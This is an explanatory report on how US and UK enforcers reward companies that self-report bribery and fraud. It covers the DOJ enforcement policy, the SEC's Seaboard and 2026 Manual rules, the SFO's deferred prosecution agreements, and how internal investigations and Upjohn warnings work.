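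New guidelines ended the pause in June 2025. Prosecutors were to concentrate on bribery that was linked to drug cartels or other international criminal groups, cost American companies business, or threatened national security. They were to leave routine business practices in other countries alone, and a senior official had to approve each new case.

The review affected old cases too. In April 2025 prosecutors dropped the charges against the two former Cognizant executives before a jury had heard the case, six years after the company paid to settle its part. Cognizant had received its declination partly for helping the department pursue individuals.

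A company that has paid a bribe has less reason to confess when investigators are pulling back. But a later administration could resume enforcement, and prosecutors generally have five years to bring a bribery charge, or longer if the scheme continued. There was also some evidence that the department would still reward companies that confessed. In August 2025 it declined to prosecute Liberty Mutual, an American insurer whose Indian subsidiary had bribed officials at state-owned banks to send it customers. The company gave up about $4.7 million.

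### Declinations under the new policy

Balt, a French maker of medical devices, became the first company to benefit from the department-wide CEP in March 2026. It had reported bribes paid to a doctor at a French hospital while it was still investigating them internally. Balt disgorged about $1.2 million, and prosecutors charged two people. Mondaq's *DOJ Issues First Resolution Under Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* notes that the case was a weak test of the new policy because earlier versions already covered foreign bribery.

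Bosch was a better test. The National Security Division handled the case over its illegal exports and confirmed on 30 March 2026 that it would apply the CEP. Under the division's previous policy, the presumption would have been only an NPA, according to Paul Hastings' *DOJ's National Security Division Issues Its First Corporate Declination*. The CEP made a declination the expected result. Prosecutors could previously decline to charge only in exceptional cases, as they did in 2025 with the Universities Space Research Association, a non-profit research body that reported export offences.

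The first declination for a healthcare company followed on 29 July 2026. Campus Eye, in New Jersey, provided services to an eye practice whose founder had allegedly billed Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme, for unnecessary tests and paid kickbacks for referrals. Prosecutors charged the founder the same day, alleging about $3.4 million in false claims, of which Medicare paid roughly $1 million. Campus Eye paid $1 million in compensation, as Mondaq's *DOJ Announces First Declination Of Criminal Charges Against Healthcare Company* reports, so it gave back about as much as the government had lost.

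The payments in these cases are small, and none of the companies paid a criminal fine. A list of declinations cannot show how many companies reported themselves and got a worse outcome.

The department has since made small additions to the policy. In April 2026 it set up a National Fraud Enforcement Division for cases involving government programmes, and a later memo requires the division's prosecutors to follow the department-wide rules, according to MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations*. In October the department began a pilot with the health department for violations of the False Claims Act, the civil law the government uses to recover money lost to fraud. Healthcare companies that report themselves may pay less than half the usual penalty (Appel, 2026, *DOJ, HHS launch self-disclosure pilot for health FCA violations*).

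### How certain is the reward?

The department says the CEP gives companies and their lawyers predictability. Matthew Galeotti, who ran the Criminal Division when it issued the May 2025 version, argues that certainty matters as much as the terms, because lawyers need to tell clients what to expect. National Law Review's *DOJ Announces First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, which reports his remarks, adds that the policy effectively obliges prosecutors to decline to prosecute when a company meets the conditions.

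*Recalibrating the Disclosure Decision*, by the law firm Steptoe, takes the opposite view. It calls every lenient outcome discretionary and therefore uncertain, and complains that the department says little about what disclosure costs or how likely the government was to find the misconduct anyway.

The two sides are describing different stages of the same decision. Once prosecutors accept that a company has met every condition, the outcome is close to certain, and more so than before the 2025 change from "presumption" to "will". But the same prosecutors still decide whether the company reported promptly, cooperated fully and remediated appropriately, and whether the offence was too egregious. The company cannot ask a court to overrule them.

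The first near-miss NPA, given to Extreme Networks, supports the sceptics. Morrison Foerster notes that it runs for three years, although the policy calls for a term of less than three. Prosecutors also gave the smallest discount available, 50%, which left a fine of $487,861. A 75% discount would have left about $244,000. These are minor sums for the company, but a firm that reports late and faces a much larger fine could not safely assume it would get the larger discount or the shorter term.

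An early answer on eligibility would help companies more than a firmer promise. With the Manhattan prosecutors' letter, a company would have learned within weeks whether it was likely to qualify, before spending millions on an investigation. The department-wide policy only encourages prosecutors to decide on eligibility and, where appropriate, tell the company as soon as practicable. Extreme Networks disclosed in October 2022 and signed its agreement four years later.

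Companies that are unsure whether they committed a crime have the most to lose from this delay. WilmerHale points out that such a company may have a good defence and that the department might never have discovered the conduct. If the company reports in the hope of a declination and prosecutors decide the report came too late, it may have to give up that defence and sign an admission of guilt in return for a lower fine.

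## What does the SEC give for cooperation?

A listed company that has paid a bribe or falsified its accounts may have to settle with the SEC as well as the Justice Department. The SEC can bring only civil cases, in which it can seek penalties, disgorgement and orders against further violations. It offers lighter charges, smaller penalties or no case at all to companies that report themselves, cooperate and remediate. But it has no equivalent of the CEP's fixed discounts, so a company cannot work out in advance how much credit it will get for reporting.

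### The Seaboard Report

The SEC's policy grew out of a case against Gisela de Leon-Meredith, a subsidiary's controller who had made the parent company's books and financial reports inaccurate and then covered it up. On 23 October the SEC (2001) settled the case, took no action against the parent, and published its reasons. The SEC did not name the parent, but a note by the law firm Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering identified it as Seaboard Corporation, and lawyers call the document the Seaboard Report.

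Within a week of learning about the problem, the company's internal auditors had done a preliminary review and told management, who told the board's audit committee. The full board then authorised an outside law firm to investigate. Four days later the company dismissed Meredith and two employees who, in its view, had supervised her badly. The next day it told the public and the SEC that it would restate its accounts. It gave the SEC the notes and transcripts of its interviews and did not use attorney-client privilege to withhold facts it had found. It also hired three accountants and tightened the subsidiary's procedures. Its share price did not fall after the announcement, which suggests that investors had lost little.

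The SEC rewards self-policing, self-reporting, remediation and cooperation. Its online guide, *Benefits of Cooperation With the Division of Enforcement*, defines self-policing as having effective controls and a good example from senior managers before the misconduct comes to light. Self-reporting includes thoroughly reviewing what happened and disclosing it promptly and completely to the public and to regulators. Remediation and cooperation mean much the same as they do at the Justice Department. The department's CEP has no separate heading for self-policing, and prosecutors look at a company's compliance programme mainly when they judge its remediation.

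The Seaboard Report contains 13 groups of questions for judging a case. Five concern the offence itself: how deliberate it was, how it arose, how high up it went, how long it lasted and how much harm it did. Six deal with how the company discovered the misconduct and responded to it. The last two are about whether the offence is likely to recur and whether the company has changed through a merger or bankruptcy. Some of the questions are very specific, such as whether the lawyers who ran the internal investigation had previously worked for management, whether anyone limited its scope, and whether the company volunteered information that the SEC might not have uncovered.

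The SEC gave these questions no weights and reserved the right to bring a case against a company that met every criterion. It warned that some offences might be too harmful for any amount of cooperation to prevent a case. The rewards can range from no enforcement action to favourable wording in the announcement of a settlement. The SEC's staff recommend an outcome, and its commissioners decide.

### Later guidance, from 2006 to 2024

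*Seaboard Returns*, a post on the securities-law blog SEC Actions, reports that by 2006 many people wondered whether the policy had survived an era of rising fines. The post cites three recent cases as signs that the policy had survived, including one against former officers of a subsidiary of the insurer MetLife.

In January of that year the SEC had published a statement on when it would fine companies. A fine on a listed company comes out of its shareholders' money, and in an accounting fraud the shareholders may also be the victims. The SEC therefore gave most weight to whether the company had gained directly from the violation and whether a penalty would compensate the injured shareholders or harm them further. The secondary factors included cooperation, remediation and the difficulty of detecting the offence. Including the difficulty of detection fits the economic argument that a penalty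 should be larger when most offenders escape.

In January 2010 the SEC extended its cooperation policy to individuals. The SEC weighs how useful a person's help is, how important the case is, how culpable the person is compared with others, and whether they accept responsibility. An employee who took part in an offence can therefore seek leniency separately from the company, which gives the company another reason to fear that someone will go to the SEC first.

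The SEC also began to use DPAs and NPAs. These agreements resemble the Justice Department's but are civil, and under a DPA the SEC holds off on filing a case. The SEC's guide lists NPAs with five companies, three of which had promptly reported bribes paid by their foreign subsidiaries.

In a May 2024 speech published by the SEC (2024), Gurbir Grewal, then its enforcement director, set out five principles for earning credit. Four were the Seaboard measures, and the fifth was to communicate with the staff early, often and in substance. Grewal urged companies to report before they knew all the facts, or even whether they had broken the law. He said cooperation had to go beyond obeying a subpoena, for example by pointing out the most important documents or telling investigators about evidence they had not requested.

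Grewal warned that reporting did not guarantee a zero penalty. He said companies that had not reported could still earn meaningful credit by investigating, repairing the damage and helping the SEC's staff. Like the CEP's discounts for late cooperation, this credit makes it less risky for a company not to report.

To discourage companies from staying silent, he told them that the question was often when the SEC would find out, not if, and cited more than 40,000 tips, complaints and referrals in fiscal 2023. The SEC brought 784 enforcement actions that year, according to Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). The ratio of actions to tips does not give the probability of detection, because many tips may have been mistaken or duplicated, but the number of tips does not show that detection is close to certain either.

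### What the 2026 Manual changed

On 24 February 2026 the SEC's Enforcement Division issued the first comprehensive revision of its Enforcement Manual, its staff's internal guide to investigations, since 2017. The SEC had offered little guidance on corporate cooperation in the 25 years since the Seaboard Report, according to Jones Day's *Key Takeaways From the SEC's Revised Enforcement Manual* (2026). The new Manual keeps Seaboard's four measures and explains them in more detail.

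The main change concerns timing. Under Seaboard, the SEC considered whether a company had disclosed its misconduct promptly. The revised manual, quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *SEC Revises Enforcement Manual for the First Time Since 2017*, gives a company credit for self-reporting if it comes forward before the staff learn of the misconduct from another source and before disclosure or a government investigation is imminent. Credit will "rarely be appropriate" once the conduct has attracted media attention or another regulator is investigating it.

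The word "rarely" gives the staff some discretion, but the SEC has no fixed terms for a near-miss disclosure. Under the CEP, Extreme Networks reported late and still received an NPA and a 50% reduction in its fine. A company that went to the SEC in those circumstances could earn credit for cooperating and remediating, but it could not know in advance how much.

The rule about other regulators also makes it risky to approach one agency at a time, because a company that reports to another regulator first may then be too late in reporting to the SEC. The Justice Department does not usually count a report made only to a regulator, so a listed company that may have committed a crime has good reason to approach the SEC and the Justice Department on the same day.

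Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results Emphasizing Focus on Fraud* (2026) notes that the Manual also emphasises the "timeliness" of cooperation. Individuals earn far less credit if they offer help after the staff have gathered most of the evidence, according to Mondaq's *The 2026 SEC Enforcement Manual Update*. This follows Kaplow and Shavell's rule that leniency should shrink as the authority's evidence grows.

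Quinn Emanuel's *Securities Enforcement Update* (2026) describes several other changes. Staff may now enter a non-prosecution agreement only in "exceptional" circumstances, rather than "limited and appropriate" ones. A Cooperation Committee is responsible for keeping credit decisions consistent. Staff should make reasonable efforts to let a company see the evidence against it before they recommend charges, but they can consider whether it failed to cooperate. Cooperation can therefore help a company defend itself as well as reduce its penalty.

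The SEC has also made the side effects of settling easier to predict. A company that settles can automatically lose privileges, such as a faster route to selling new shares, and losing them can matter more than the penalty. Since September 2025 the SEC has again considered a settlement offer together with any request to keep such privileges. If it accepts the offer but refuses the request, the company usually has five business days to withdraw. The change helps companies that settle whether or not they reported themselves, so it does little to encourage reporting.

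Quinn Emanuel concludes that cooperation credit is still "discretionary and unquantified".

### Two companies that reported themselves

Cloopen, a Chinese provider of cloud communications, paid no penalty for an accounting fraud. Two managers had arranged for the company to record revenue too early, which overstated its results for several quarters. Cloopen reported itself to the SEC within a few days of starting an internal investigation. It then summarised interviews with witnesses in China, translated important documents and dismissed or disciplined the people involved. The SEC credited the company's report and cooperation when it announced the settlement in February 2024.

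Perella Weinberg, an American investment bank, also reported itself but had to pay $2.5 million. It was one of ten firms that the SEC charged in September 2023 with widespread failures to keep records. The SEC gave it credit for reporting, and the firms that had not come forward paid substantially more. Perella Weinberg still paid more for poor record-keeping than a firm whose managers had committed fraud, which paid no penalty.

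The SEC's summaries of the two cases do not explain the difference. Its 2006 statement suggests one possible reason: a penalty for Cloopen would have fallen on shareholders whom the fraud had already misled, while Perella Weinberg's shareholders were not the obvious victims of missing records. The SEC may also have wanted to keep penalties proportionate across the group of ten firms. A company deciding whether to report could not have predicted either result from the Seaboard questions.

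Some companies have avoided penalties through remediation. In fiscal 2026 the SEC imposed no penalty on an online marketplace for guns and hunting products that had misstated its accounts, or on an electronics manufacturer with false inventory entries. Legal 500's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results For Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) attributes both outcomes to extensive remedial steps.

Two firms that failed to fix weaknesses they knew about paid much more. According to Legal 500, a fixed-income investment firm paid $100 million and a broker-dealer paid $20 million.

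### What "cooperation noted" measures

The Securities Enforcement Empirical Database (SEED), a project of New York University and the consultancy Cornerstone Research, tracks SEC actions against companies listed on major US exchanges and their subsidiaries. Carmy-Wiechman and Patti report in *SEED Findings on the SEC Enforcement Actions against Public Companies* that the SEC noted cooperation by 73% of the defendants that settled in fiscal 2025, compared with an average of 65% over the previous nine years. The figure for fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, was 53%, the lowest since 2014, according to NYU Law.

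| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New actions against public companies and subsidiaries | 56 | 16 |
| Defendants with cooperation noted | 73% | 53% |
| Total monetary settlements | $808 million | $0.2 billion |
| Median monetary settlement | $4.0 million | $1.0 million |

These percentages do not show how much credit companies received. SEED counts a company as cooperating if it reported itself, remediated the problem, or had its cooperation mentioned in the SEC's announcement. A company that reported its own fraud and one that only improved its controls after being caught can therefore both count. Cloopen and Perella Weinberg would fall into the same category, although Cloopen paid nothing and Perella Weinberg paid $2.5 million.

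Measuring credit would require comparing each company that cooperated with similar companies that did not, to estimate what it would have paid otherwise. For some companies, the SEC's public mention of their cooperation may have been much of the reward. The SEC listed favourable wording among the possible benefits in 2001, and Grewal described it as a way for companies to show their good conduct in public.

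SEED also leaves out companies that cooperated so well that the SEC brought no case. Seaboard would not have appeared in such a database. In fiscal 2025 the staff recommended no action against some parties that had reported themselves, cooperated or remediated, according to the SEC statement reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). If the SEC dropped more of these cases, the share of cooperators in SEED could fall even though the SEC was rewarding cooperation more.

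The 2026 figures also cover very few companies. The SEC noted cooperation but ordered no payment for 16% of settling defendants, the highest share since 2010. The smallest group that fits both this figure and the 53% with cooperation noted is 19 defendants, ten of whom had cooperation noted, including three who paid nothing. With so few cases, one or two more settlements could have changed the percentages noticeably.

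### Does falling enforcement weaken the incentive?

WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) shows that SEC enforcement fell sharply, from 583 actions of all kinds in fiscal 2024 to 456 in 2025 and 348 in 2026. Actions against public companies fell faster, by 71% in 2026 alone. The SEC brought no foreign bribery cases in the first half of fiscal 2026, according to Brattle's *First Half of FY26 SEC Enforcement Activity* (2026).

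Suppose reporting costs a company $2 million in legal fees and lawsuits, and the SEC then waives the penalty. If the SEC catches a company that stayed silent, the company pays $6 million in fees and lawsuits plus a $4 million penalty, so reporting is cheaper if its chance of being caught is above 20%. If the penalty falls to $1 million, that threshold rises to about 29%. If the chance of being caught also falls in line with the number of cases against public companies, a company whose risk was 25%, and which would have reported, now has a risk of about 7% and stays silent.

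The actual risk has probably fallen less than that. More than half of the 2025 actions against public companies came in the first quarter, before the SEC's leadership changed. Mondaq's *SEC Enforcement Director Reflects On “Transitionary” Year For The Division* reports that David Woodcock, who became enforcement director in May 2026, has said a long government shutdown and a review that closed many investigations also affected the 2026 figures. WilmerHale warns clients that lower numbers do not mean lower risk. It expects the SEC's new Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics, which uses AI to look for signs of misconduct, to spot problems earlier. Whistleblowers still send the SEC thousands of tips a year.

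Like the pause in foreign bribery cases, the slowdown may end while firms are still at risk, because the SEC generally has five years to seek a penalty.

The SEC's focus on individuals gives executives a further reason to stay silent. In fiscal 2026, two-thirds of its standalone cases, which exclude follow-on proceedings to bar or suspend people, included charges against at least one person (SEC, 2026). The gun marketplace avoided a penalty through remediation, but the SEC charged three of its former executives with fraud.

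## What does the UK's Serious Fraud Office offer, and have firms taken it up?

The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) investigates and prosecutes the most serious fraud, bribery and corruption in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Since 24 April 2025 it has promised to invite any company that promptly reports itself and fully cooperates to negotiate a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), unless there are exceptional circumstances. The offer is less generous than the American one, because the company still faces a suspended charge and a penalty, and a judge must approve the deal. The SFO does not publish how many companies have reported themselves. It has concluded one DPA since making the offer, with a company that had reported itself in 2018.

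### What a company must report, and when

English law places no general duty on companies to report their own wrongdoing (Braamskamp, Blake and colleagues, 2025, *The SFO's Corporate Guidance*). Under its current guidance, the SFO asks companies that choose to report to disclose all the relevant facts they know, including the suspected offences, the people involved inside and outside the firm, and the countries concerned. They should also say where the main evidence is and whether anyone might destroy it or move assets out of reach.

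A company need not investigate fully before reporting to the SFO. The SFO expects a company with direct evidence of an offence to report soon after learning of it, while one with less clear evidence may investigate further before deciding whether to report. The SFO sets no deadline in days, but it treats failure to report within a reasonable time as a reason to prosecute.

Telling another authority does not count as self-reporting unless the company tells the SFO at the same time or immediately afterwards. A bank that has to inform its regulator can still earn credit by informing the SFO too.

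Since 13 October 2026 a company's lawyers have been able to discuss a possible report with the SFO's Director of Legal Services without naming the company. This may settle whether the SFO is the right agency, but not much else. WilmerHale's *UK SFO Offers Companies Early Dialogue but the Self-Reporting Dilemma Remains* (2026) points out that lawyers who describe the case hypothetically will get only hypothetical reassurance, while a detailed account may reveal the company's identity. The SFO shares a note of the contact with its Intelligence Division and has not explained how it will treat the information.

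When a company reports itself, the SFO says it will contact the company within 48 business hours and decide within six months whether to open an investigation. Where possible, it will finish DPA negotiations within six months of the company accepting an invitation to negotiate. Until October 2026 it said only that it would "seek to" meet such commitments, according to Burges Salmon's *‘Would You Like To Test The Waters?’* (2026).

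The investigation itself has no deadline beyond "a reasonably prompt time frame". SFO investigations last four years and three months on average, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026). At that rate, a company could wait five years between reporting and settling, although the average covers all kinds of cases and a cooperative company's case might move faster.

### What counts as cooperation

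A company that has reported itself must still cooperate to receive an invitation. The SFO expects it to do more than obey legal demands. The company should preserve evidence, find and translate relevant documents, including those abroad or held by other firms, and identify everyone involved. It should make staff available for interview, and former staff where possible. If it runs an internal investigation, it should discuss the scope with the SFO early, give notice before interviewing witnesses, and delay the interviews if asked. It should also explain how its compliance programme worked at the time of the offence and what it has changed since.

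The SFO values it when a company waives legal privilege over interview records, but says it will not penalise a company for validly claiming privilege. The Court of Appeal strengthened the right to claim privilege in 2018, in a case about the mining company ENRC.

The SFO regards some conduct as uncooperative, such as reporting to a foreign agency for tactical advantage, hiding individuals' roles, deliberately delaying information, and sending so much material that it slows investigators down.

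Incomplete disclosure can set back a firm's negotiations with the SFO, as it did for Ultra Electronics, a British defence supplier. In 2018 the company reported suspected corruption in Algeria, and in 2021 the SFO invited it to negotiate a DPA. In July 2022, late in the talks, Ultra disclosed previously unreported information about its conduct in Oman, and the SFO withdrew from the negotiations that November. According to Mondaq's *Ultra Electronics DPA* (2026), the company's new owner, the private equity firm Advent, then replaced the management and the compliance team, waived privilege over investigation reports, and helped the SFO reach former employees. A judge approved the DPA on 1 May 2026. Ultra agreed to pay a £10 million penalty and £4.8 million of the SFO's costs, and to report on its compliance programme every year for three years.

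### An invitation to negotiate

The SFO's previous guidance, from August 2019, described good cooperation but warned that even full cooperation guaranteed no particular outcome. A self-report was only a "relevant consideration" in deciding whether to prosecute, according to WilmerHale's *UK Serious Fraud Office Issues New Self-Reporting and Corporate Cooperation Guidance* (2025). The 2025 version specified the outcome, and Nick Ephgrave, then the SFO's director, called it "as good as a cast iron guarantee".

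The SFO guarantees only an invitation to negotiate. The two sides must still agree terms, and a judge must find that the agreement is in the interests of justice and that its terms are fair, reasonable and proportionate. The SFO also decides, with hindsight, whether the report was prompt, the cooperation full and the circumstances exceptional.

A company that meets every SFO condition normally gives up its profit, as it would under the CEP, but it also faces a suspended charge and pays a penalty. The law requires that penalty to be broadly comparable to the fine a court would have imposed after a guilty plea. British prosecutors have no equivalent of a declination with disgorgement. They can decline to charge a company, but BCL Solicitors' *Corporate Self-Reporting* (2026) explains that they cannot then impose enforceable terms or a financial penalty.

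### Standard Bank, Rolls-Royce and Skansen

Three early cases gave companies reason to doubt that reporting would benefit them. Standard Bank signed the UK's first deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) in November 2015. Its sister company in Tanzania had paid $6 million to a local firm, allegedly to bribe officials, while the two banks were seeking to raise $600 million for the Tanzanian government. Standard Bank reported this within weeks. It paid a penalty of $16.8 million, gave up $8.4 million in fees and paid Tanzania about $7 million in compensation and interest. The judge had reduced the penalty by a third, the same as the maximum discount a company can normally get for pleading guilty.

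Rolls-Royce, the aircraft engine maker, got a larger discount even though it had not come forward on its own initiative. The SFO had asked it for information in 2012 after allegations appeared on the internet. Pinsent Masons' *Corporate confessions to serious fraud office almost double in last year* (2013) says that Rolls-Royce reported itself, but only after the SFO's request. The company then revealed far more than investigators had known, including bribery in several countries over more than two decades. In January 2017 it signed a DPA, the judge halved the penalty, and the company paid £497 million plus costs.

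Rolls-Royce got its discount for help that few companies could match, and the SFO might never have found much of what the company handed over. But a board comparing the two cases could reasonably conclude that it was safe to wait for investigators and then cooperate very well.

Skansen Interiors, an office refurbishment company with about 30 employees, fared worse than either. In 2014 its new managers discovered that the managing director had arranged bribes to win contracts worth £6 million. They investigated, dismissed him and reported the matter to the authorities. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which handles most criminal cases in England and Wales, charged the company anyway. In February 2018 a jury rejected Skansen's defence that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. By then the company was dormant and had no assets, so the judge imposed no punishment. A DPA would have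 achieved little, since Skansen could neither pay a penalty nor reform.

The SFO did not bring the Skansen case, and its April 2025 promise covers only its own decisions. A small company may therefore report to the SFO and learn that another agency is better placed to handle the matter, having revealed its offence without being sure of an invitation from anyone.

### Has the threat of prosecution grown?

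To convict a company of most offences, prosecutors used to have to prove that its "directing mind and will", usually a director, had committed the crime. This was hard in large companies, where many people share decisions. Since December 2023, companies have also been criminally liable for economic crimes that a senior manager commits while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. BCL Solicitors, which defends companies in such cases, notes that this could cover a head of department acting against company policy.

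Since 1 September 2025, it has also been an offence for a large organisation to fail to prevent fraud. The organisation is liable when an employee, agent, subsidiary or other associate commits a fraud intending to benefit it, even if no senior manager knew. An organisation is large if it meets two of three tests, which are more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover, and more than £18 million in assets. It has a defence if it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Mondaq's *New UK Serious Fraud Office Guidance On Corporate Compliance Programmes* reports that the SFO will assess early in an investigation whether that defence is likely to succeed.

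These laws make it riskier for a company to stay silent, because prosecutors can now prove their case more easily. But the fraud offence covers only conduct since September 2025, and SFO investigations often take years. When asked, the SFO (2026) would neither confirm nor deny that it had opened any investigations into the new offence.

BCL Solicitors argues that such offences can also discourage companies from looking for wrongdoing. A company that finds a serious fraud will struggle to persuade a court that its procedures were reasonable, because hindsight will reveal missed warnings. Arlen and Kraakman raised the same problem about monitoring staff. But the defence also gives companies a reason to look, since one that never checks for fraud will find it hard to show that its procedures were reasonable.

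### Have more companies come forward?

The last published counts of self-reports, given by Pinsent Masons, are 7 for 2010–11 and 12 for 2011–12. The SFO later refused to release figures for 2012 to 2014, and the UK's information-rights regulator, the ICO, accepted that publishing them could harm the detection of crime (*Serious Fraud Office*, 2015). In October 2021 a minister told Parliament that the SFO held no breakdown showing how many referrals came from companies reporting themselves (Parallel Parliament, *Serious Fraud Office*, 2021).

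The SFO received about 1,500 referrals of all kinds in 2025–26, the first year of the new offer, close to the 1,510 in 2020–21. The total is a poor measure of self-reporting, because even a doubling of self-reports from 12 to 24 would barely change it.

Curzon and Sallybanks (2026) write in *Revised Corporate Cooperation Guidance* that the SFO made its 2025 offer after self-reports fell. They think it is too early to judge the result, but suggest that the SFO's decision to revise the guidance 18 months later may mean the offer had not worked.

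The SFO concluded 12 DPAs between 2014 and July 2021, then none until Ultra's in May 2026. During that gap it obtained guilty pleas from Petrofac, an oil services company, and Glencore, a commodities trader. The gap began well before the 2025 offer, and Ultra reported itself seven years before the offer, so neither the gap nor Ultra's DPA is evidence of how companies have responded to it. At the SFO's usual speed, a company that reported in summer 2025 might not sign a DPA until about 2030.

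### Is the offer too thin?

BCL Solicitors argues that companies have little reason to accept the SFO's offer. A DPA can bring a penalty and reputational damage comparable to those of a conviction, silence will probably have no consequences, and a company that gets caught may still get a DPA by cooperating. BCL also notes that the individuals accused in DPA cases were almost always acquitted or never prosecuted. Clifford Chance's *SFO taking a forceful but flexible approach to enforcement* (2026) adds that judges have greatly reduced the fines of several companies that the SFO prosecuted, which further narrows the gap between a DPA and a conviction.

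The financial advantage of reporting can be small. Suppose a company made £15 million from a bribe and faces a £30 million fine before any discount. If it reports itself and gets half off the fine, it pays £30 million in all, its £15 million profit plus a £15 million fine. If it stays silent, is caught and pleads guilty, it gets a third off the fine and pays £35 million in all. Legal costs aside, reporting is cheaper on average only if the chance of being caught is above about 86%. If the company could expect half off even after being caught, as Rolls-Royce got, reporting would never be cheaper. If reporting earned it an American-style declination, it would pay only its £15 million profit, and the threshold would fall to 43%.

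The SFO's offer is worth more to a company that depends on public contracts, because a conviction could exclude it from them. If a guilty plea cost the company in the example another £25 million in lost business, its threshold would fall from 86% to 50%.

BCL presents the American policy as a better model and cites the 67% rise in foreign bribery disclosures during the Justice Department's Pilot Program. But the department was also adding foreign bribery prosecutors at the time, so leniency may not explain all of the rise.

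The SFO has responded mostly by emphasising detection. In June 2026 Graham McNulty, who had replaced Ephgrave as interim director at the end of March, called the guidance "the strongest possible offer to responsible corporates". He also warned that "not self-reporting is a gamble and the odds are getting worse", according to Mondaq's *SFO Sets Out Plans For More Proactive Enforcement* (2026). The SFO is building a system to link intelligence across cases and plans to use surveillance more efficiently. Whistleblowers made 335 disclosures to it in 2025–26, up from 175 in 2020–21. The government supports paying whistleblowers and is consulting on how a reward scheme should work.

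The odds may be getting worse for companies that stay silent, but they would have to worsen a great deal to change the answer in the example. The SFO announced only five new criminal investigations in 2025–26. Law360's *The Top White-Collar Crime Cases In 2026* (2026) notes that the SFO's prosecution over London Mining collapsed in the first half of 2026. A larger discount for companies that report, or a smaller one for those that wait, would make reporting worthwhile at lower odds of detection. The SFO can propose such terms in a DPA, but the judge has to approve them.

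## How does an internal investigation work, and whom does it protect?

A company can hardly decide whether to report an offence until it knows roughly what happened, so it usually hires outside lawyers to find out. The lawyers act for the company. Employees normally have to answer their questions or risk dismissal, and the company can pass the answers to prosecutors in return for cooperation credit. An employee may therefore help build a criminal case against themselves without their own lawyer present.

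### From the first allegation to the prosecutors

Companies usually keep these investigations confidential, but two of them led to court cases in which judges described the work in detail. Broadcom, a California chip maker, investigated in 2006 whether it had accounted properly for its employees' stock options. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered the conduct of Broadcom's lawyers in *United States v. Ruehle* (2009). Deutsche Bank began investigating in 2010 whether its traders had manipulated LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate based on banks' estimates of their own borrowing costs. A federal district judge in Manhattan examined that investigation in *United States v. Connolly* (2019).

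The first allegation often comes from outside the company. In March 2006 the Wall Street Journal began a series of articles about companies that backdated stock options, and in May an investor group named Broadcom as one of them. A stock option lets an employee buy shares later at a fixed price. A company that chooses the grant date afterwards can pick a day when the share price was low, which is legal only if it records the benefit as an expense. In April 2010 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, wrote to Deutsche Bank asking it to have outside lawyers review its LIBOR submissions.

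The company next decides who should hire the lawyers. Management can do so in a routine case, but if senior managers may be involved, the job should go to directors who had no part in the matter, either the audit committee, which oversees the accounts, or a special committee with its own lawyers.

On 18 May 2006, Broadcom's audit committee hired the law firm Irell & Manella to run an internal investigation. Irell had helped take Broadcom public, had profited from owning its shares, and was defending the company and some of its managers in a lawsuit. The chief financial officer, William Ruehle, took part in the decision to investigate. The board chose not to appoint a panel of independent directors to oversee the work, although an Irell partner warned that it would need one, with separate lawyers, if doubts arose about the integrity of managers or directors.

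The company then has to stop anyone from deleting records, and its lawyers collect and search them. Paul Weiss, the law firm that investigated for Deutsche Bank, reviewed 158 million electronic documents and hundreds of thousands of hours of audio recordings.

Lawyers usually interview people who can explain the business before they confront those under suspicion. Walter Ricciardi, the partner who led the Deutsche Bank inquiry, testified that his team knew nothing about LIBOR at first. They spoke to the people involved in submitting the rates, learned that trading was connected to the submissions, and began interviewing traders. They held nearly 200 interviews with more than 50 employees.

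The lawyers report what they find to whoever hired them. In August 2006 Broadcom also had its lawyers, Irell, tell its auditors, Ernst & Young, everything they had learned. In January 2007 the company restated its accounts to include $2.2 billion in additional pay expenses.

The directors can decide on disclosure at the end of the investigation or commit to it early. Within days of hiring Irell, Broadcom's audit committee made clear it would cooperate with regulators and report any problems itself if necessary. A year later the company allowed government investigators to question Irell's lawyers about their interviews. Deutsche Bank could not earn credit for self-reporting, because regulators had raised the matter first. Its lawyers instead gave the authorities regular updates, pointed out important messages and summarised what employees had said. In January 2015 they submitted a long written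 report, which also argued that the bank could lose its licences and many of its clients if it were convicted of a crime. Three months later the bank signed a DPA with a $775 million penalty, and a British subsidiary agreed to plead guilty.

Investigations vary so much in length and cost that a typical figure for either would mean little. Broadcom restated its accounts about eight months after hiring Irell, while Deutsche Bank's inquiry lasted nearly five years. Ricciardi said the Deutsche Bank inquiry was ten times larger than any other he had worked on. The judge put its cost at $10 million, which seems low for so much work and may leave out much of what the bank spent.

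### The Upjohn warning

In January 1976, when the SEC was encouraging companies to disclose foreign payments, accountants told the drug company Upjohn that one of its foreign subsidiaries had paid government officials to win business. Its general counsel, Gerard Thomas, consulted outside lawyers and the chairman, then gathered information from employees abroad. The US tax authority later demanded the records. Upjohn refused, claiming attorney-client privilege, which lets clients withhold from courts and agencies confidential communications made with a lawyer to get legal advice. Two lower courts rejected the claim, as Rothstein recounts in *The Story of Upjohn Co. v. United States*.

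In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a company can claim privilege over what its employees tell its lawyers. The justices reasoned that privilege encourages clients to speak frankly to their lawyers, and that a company's lawyers often need to hear from junior employees as well as its leaders. Only the conversation is privileged, so government investigators can still ask an employee what happened.

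The privilege belongs to the company, and employees may not realise this when they talk to a friendly lawyer. Lawyers therefore begin interviews with what they call an Upjohn warning. They tell the employee that:

- they represent the company and not the employee;
- the company alone controls the privilege over the conversation;
- the company may waive it and tell the government, or anyone else, what the employee said;
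- the employee may wish to consult a separate lawyer.

This warning differs from the police caution to which lawyers sometimes compare it, because a suspect can refuse to answer the police without breaking any duty to an employer. Deutsche Bank's staff rules required employees to cooperate with investigations, and Ricciardi testified that the choice was basically to cooperate or find another job. Gavin Black, one of the traders Ricciardi's firm interviewed, received the warning but had no lawyer at his first three interviews. The firm's lawyers do not seem to have told him beforehand what they would ask.

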